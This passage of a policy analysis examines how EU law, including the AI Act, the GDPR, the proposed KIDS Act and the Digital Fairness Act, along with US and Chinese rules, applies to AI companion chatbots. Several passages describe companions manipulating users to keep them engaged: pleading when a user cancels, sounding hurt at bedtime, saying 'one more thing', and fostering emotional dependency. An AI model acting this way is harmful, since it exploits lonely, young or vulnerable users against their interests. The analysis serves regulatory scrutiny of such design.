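An objection starts the EU safeguard procedure under Article 81. The Commission consults the national authority and the company, and in Article 5 cases decides within 60 days whether the national measure is justified. If it is, every member state has to follow it; otherwise, the country that imposed it has to withdraw it. Sixty days is short for a dispute over whether an AI companion gradually displaced its users' friends, so the national authority would need to gather its evidence beforehand, and the Act sets no deadline for doing that.

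Consumer organisations can also enforce the AI Act in court through collective actions. The European Commission says in its Guidelines that the bans have direct effect, so people can rely on them before national courts and ask for an interim injunction.

### The AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises some systems itself. Under the original Act, it could do so only where one company had developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. According to the Commission's announcement of the political agreement in May 2026, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, the amendment gives the Office stronger powers over some systems, among them systems that run on a general-purpose model or form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

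The AI Office is therefore likely to oversee ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI. A national authority would probably oversee a companion for older people made by a small company that rents its model from another company. That authority may have only a few AI specialists, although the product's users are more vulnerable than the average ChatGPT user.

### Fines, and the absence of cases

The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except for small and medium-sized companies, where the lower figure applies. A large group with a turnover of 100 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 7 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of 8 million up to 560,000. Many companion makers are small and may worry more about an order to withdraw their product than about the fine.

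Authorities set the amount of the fine based on how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much harm they suffered. They also consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and what it did to reduce the harm.

As of early December 2026, no decision or formal investigation under the manipulation, vulnerability or emotion recognition bans is publicly known. This does not show that companies comply, because authorities have had the power to fine for only 16 months, some started late, and they may have settled concerns with companies informally. Each authority must report to the Commission every year on the prohibited practices it found and the measures it took. If the Commission published those reports, outsiders could tell whether authorities have looked at companion AI and found nothing, or have not looked.

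### Italy's case against Replika

The nearest precedent comes from data protection law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile people because the app was meant to affect users' moods. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but did not check their age.

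In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros. It found that at the time of the 2023 order the company had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no way to verify age, although it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks Luka added later still had flaws. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained the model behind Replika.

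Concern about emotional harm prompted this case, but the Garante only had to show that a legal basis, a proper notice and an age check were missing. That is far easier than proving that a chatbot made someone lonelier. However, the remedy addresses only those three failures, so Luka could fix them all without changing what Replika replies when a user wants to cancel.

Data protection law may be a greater threat to a small company than the AI Act. Its maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, and the cap is no lower for small firms. The start-up with a turnover of 8 million could in theory be fined 20 million for mishandling users' data, but at most 560,000 under the AI Act for exploiting their dementia. Fines have to be proportionate, so it would never pay the full 20 million, but it is odd that mishandling data carries the higher maximum.

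### Laws that apply below the harm threshold

BEUC calls the AI Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". Several other EU laws apply without proof of significant harm, though legislators did not design any of them for companion AI.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from misleading consumers or putting undue pressure on them. It covers decisions to buy, pay and cancel, and the Commission's 2021 guidance also includes decisions to keep using a service. A companion that pleads with a user who is trying to unsubscribe could therefore breach the directive if the plea significantly impairs the user's freedom of choice. Authorities assessing pressure consider whether a company knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That could help the 45-year-old man whose loneliness the vulnerability ban does not cover,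 at least if he had told the companion about a bereavement or a breakdown, but it would help him less if he was simply bored in a new city.

Data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs what a company may do with conversations. What a user writes about depression or sex is specially protected, and the company normally needs explicit consent to process it. Consent to a chat about a bad day does not cover using that chat to time a sales offer. The GDPR also requires fair processing and lets users have their data deleted. But a company that clearly explains how it uses data and obtains valid consent can still build a companion that sounds hurt when the user says goodnight.

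The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a companion does not obviously fit that definition, though an app where users publish characters for one another might. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, unless the company is a micro or small enterprise. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks to minors. The Commission has preliminarily found TikTok in breach over addictive features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, and has opened proceedings against Snapchat over the protection of minors. The TikTok finding is the more useful parallel for companions because it concerns addictive design rather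 than harmful content.

Product safety law covers the devices. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe, including for mental health. A new Toy Safety Regulation will apply from August 2030 and requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health. Until then, toymakers follow a 2009 directive that predates toys with language models. Safety authorities can order recalls and have long done so for toys that pose choking or burn hazards, but it is harder to test in a laboratory whether a toy makes a child anxious about leaving it.

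People seeking compensation have to rely on other laws, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. Claimants don't have to prove that the company was at fault, but they do have to show a defect, damage and a causal link, with some help from presumptions. A family in the position of the Belgian man's widow would have a better chance under this directive than before.

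### The KIDS Act proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026 explicitly addresses emotional dependency. "KIDS Act" stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". Article 14 deals with chatbots, although most of the public debate has been about the proposal's age limits for social media.

The proposal defines two kinds of system, AI companions and general conversational chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, finds the boundary between them hard to predict but thinks the distinction matters little legally, because the same duties apply to both. A provider cannot avoid Article 14 by calling its companion an assistant.

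If minors can access the system, its provider must avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The provider must also assess the risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards. If the chatbot is part of a social network, video platform or game, it may not switch on automatically or appear prominently. In those cases, nobody may encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.

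For children, Article 14 would be much easier to enforce than the vulnerability ban in Article 5. In the case of the 13-year-old boy whose maths tutor became his confidant, an authority relying on Article 5 has to show exploitation, material distortion, and significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely. Under Article 14, it would only have to show that the design is likely to make children dependent.

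It would still have to distinguish dependency from attachment, which is no easier under this proposal than elsewhere. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's statement that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Article 14 does not go that far. As Roeingh reads it, the proposal targets design choices that turn companionship into dependency but leaves companionship itself lawful.

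Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly deal with model training, although a chatbot may learn to be endlessly agreeable during training. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the duty covers a system's behaviours whatever their cause. A provider would have to prevent sulky replies, for example, even if the model learned to produce them in training. But an authority investigating why the model produces such replies might need clearer powers to examine its training.

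A more serious weakness is that micro and small companies, including many companion makers, do not have to monitor risks after launch. Monitoring is the duty best suited to finding dependency, which often takes months to develop and is likely to be missed by a test before launch.

#### Memory

Article 14 would also prevent these systems, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The Commission argues in recital 32 that lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier conversations did not make the model more engaging to adults, so the limit may reduce attachment less than its drafters hope.

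The proposal makes an exception where memory is necessary for safety. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening. A chatbot with no record of this the next morning could miss what the child needed. But a provider cannot always tell which remarks will matter later. A child who writes that nobody would notice if she were gone may be joking or may be in danger. To use the exception well, the provider would have to store more than it uses and keep the stored data from the staff who design the product's sales offers.

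#### Tutors, toys and adults

Galissaire's list of regulated services does not include AI tutors, so a tutor would be regulated only if it met one of the two definitions. A tutor that talks about any subject a pupil raises could be a general conversational chatbot, and one that asks a pupil every afternoon how he is feeling could be a companion. Software that only sets and marks fractions exercises is probably neither. A talking toy could also qualify as a companion, since it is made to be a child's friend.

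The limit on memory could make a tutor covered by Article 14 less useful, because by default it could no longer return to a mistake the pupil made last week. The legislature could solve this by allowing a tutor to remember what a child has learned but not what she has confided.

The proposed KIDS Act is not aimed at adults, but some might benefit in practice because its duties apply unless the provider has established through an age check that the user is over 18. An 82-year-old woman who had never proved her age would get the version designed for children, which would not use a hurt voice at bedtime and would not remember her from one day to the next. Once she had shown her identity card, the company could restore both features, and the Act would no longer protect her, even if she had dementia.

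#### Parental control and the age limit

The proposal would generally keep children under 13 from having social media accounts, but they could use AI companions if their parents enabled and controlled access. The European Parliament's consumer protection committee had wanted a firmer rule. In October 2025 it voted 32 to 5 for a minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without parental consent, the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* reports.

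It is doubtful that parents can do this well. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey, commissioned by the think tank interface, of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 per cent said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26 per cent according to parents. In the same age group, 16 per cent regularly used AI companions, although the terms of most such services exclude children under 13. Only 32 per cent of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with this technology.

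The survey gives some reason to single out companions. Among teenagers who used them, 59 per cent felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45 per cent for general-purpose chatbots. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38 per cent of all respondents. Galissaire rightly warns that this is not evidence of addiction and that unhappy teenagers may be the ones who seek out companions. She asks why the proposal treats social media as the greater danger for a child of 12. These figures don't support the Commission's ranking, though a parent who knows what a companion is for may handle it better than a blanket rule would.

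#### Enforcement and current status

The authorities that enforce the AI Act would also enforce the KIDS Act against companions and chatbots, while those that enforce the Digital Services Act would handle social media, gaming platforms and app stores. An authority investigating a children's companion could therefore choose between Article 5 of the AI Act and Article 14 of the KIDS Act. It would probably choose Article 14 unless the harm was serious enough to justify the heavier fines under Article 5, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might eventually matter mainly for adults.

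The proposed EU KIDS Act is not yet law. The Commission collected comments until 26 November 2026 and will pass a summary to Parliament and Council, which have to agree on the text, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. In *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, supports covering AI companions and general chatbots in one framework, arguing that existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependency. It also wants independent verification of the protections, which would reduce reliance on providers' own risk assessments.

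### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

Adults stand to gain more from a second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026. It is meant to tackle unfair commercial practices online, according to the European Commission's announcement, *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, turn its substance into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations.

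The Commission interprets Article 5 using concepts from the directive, such as the average consumer. Repealing the directive should not unsettle the bans, because the new regulation would keep its substance and older judgments would remain useful. But the wording on vulnerability would change. The directive refers to consumers' "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal replaces "infirmity" with "disability" and adds a specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement.

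This is wider than the vulnerability ban, which matters for companion AI. A man of 45 whose wife has just died could qualify as a vulnerable consumer without being old, disabled or poor. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough, and he would have to show that it impaired his judgement.

Addictive design was one of the problems that led the Commission to review consumer law. Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only platforms and excludes practices that fall under consumer or data protection law. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the new rule would apply whatever the trader's business model, so it would cover a companion app with no public content.

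Applying Article 10 to an AI chatbot raises two questions. The first is whether the companion's own words are part of the "interface". Linky's notification settings clearly are, but a character that begs the user to stay is producing conversation. A court should count that conversation as part of the interface, since a companion has hardly any other interface. The second question is whether staying up to talk is economic behaviour. It surely is if the user pays by the minute or sees advertisements. If the user pays a flat subscription, a company could argue that an extra hour costs the user nothing.

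The proposal would also bar traders from targeting advertising through profiling that uses especially sensitive data, such as health data, or at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. It would make prices personalised through profiling unlawful if they were reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the consumer was a minor or vulnerable. That could cover a provider that charged the widow more per call with her companion because its profiling showed how lonely she was.

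Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy but gives companies a reason not to find out. The rule should not help makers of companion AI much, because users tell companions their age and diagnoses without being asked. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog adds that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising does not include it.

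Under the proposal, the Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements and fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. Parliament and Council had not yet taken positions when the proposal came out, so the old directive will continue to apply to companies for some time.

### Rules on companions in the United States and China

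Some places outside the EU already have rules written for AI companions. Lawmakers have to decide which products such rules cover, and the answer is not obvious. Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, observes that people find companionship and emotional support in chatbots built into social platforms, in stand-alone general chatbots and in dedicated apps.

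New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must disclose at the start and at least every three hours that the companion is not human, and they must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law may well apply to ElliQ, which New York's Office for the Aging distributes, because ElliQ remembers its users and starts conversations.

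California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a published protocol on suicide and self-harm, and must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right the AI Act does not give.

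Legislators removed a provision from the California bill that would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the method used by the addictive game in the Commission's Guidelines. The laws in both states mostly require disclosure and crisis response. A companion could comply with either law and still try to keep its user talking by saying "one more thing" whenever they wanted to leave.

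Draft measures published by China's Cyberspace Administration in December 2025 would go much further. They cover AI products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would be barred from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. They would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene when someone shows extreme emotions or addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user speaks of suicide. The final measures may differ.

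Unlike either American law, the draft also has a provision for older users. Providers must encourage them to name an emergency contact, and must inform that contact if the user's life, health or property is in danger. Providers must not simulate an older user's relatives.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability ban, AI Act | People vulnerable due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Exploitation, material distortion and actual or likely significant harm | The practice must stop |
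| KIDS Act proposal, Article 14 | Minors, and users not shown to be over 18 | A companion or general chatbot that minors can access | No design likely to create emotional dependency, limited memory, risk assessment |
| New York | All users | Simulating a sustained relationship | Regular disclosure, suicide protocol |
| California, SB 243 | All users, with more for known minors | Being able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclosure where users could be misled, suicide protocol, breaks for minors |
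| China, draft of December 2025 | All users, with more for minors and older people | Imitating a human personality and interacting emotionally | No aim of inducing dependence, monitoring of users' emotions, intervention, emergency contacts |

All these rules except the vulnerability ban apply according to the type of product, so an authority can enforce them without showing that significant harm has happened or is likely. But they also apply to companions that do people good. A reminder every three hours is a small burden. The monitoring in the Chinese draft is a much larger one, because a provider would have to read intimate conversations continuously to judge how dependent each user had become. In the EU, a provider that did this by analysing voices or faces would be running a high-risk emotion recognition system.

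The Chinese rule on relatives is a clearer choice. It would stop a company from cloning a dead husband's voice for a widow with dementia. Under Article 5, an authority would have to show that the voice distorted her behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, her significant harm. But the Chinese rule would also deny the voice to an 82-year-old woman with a clear mind who knows that her husband is dead and that the voice is a machine, and still wants to hear it.
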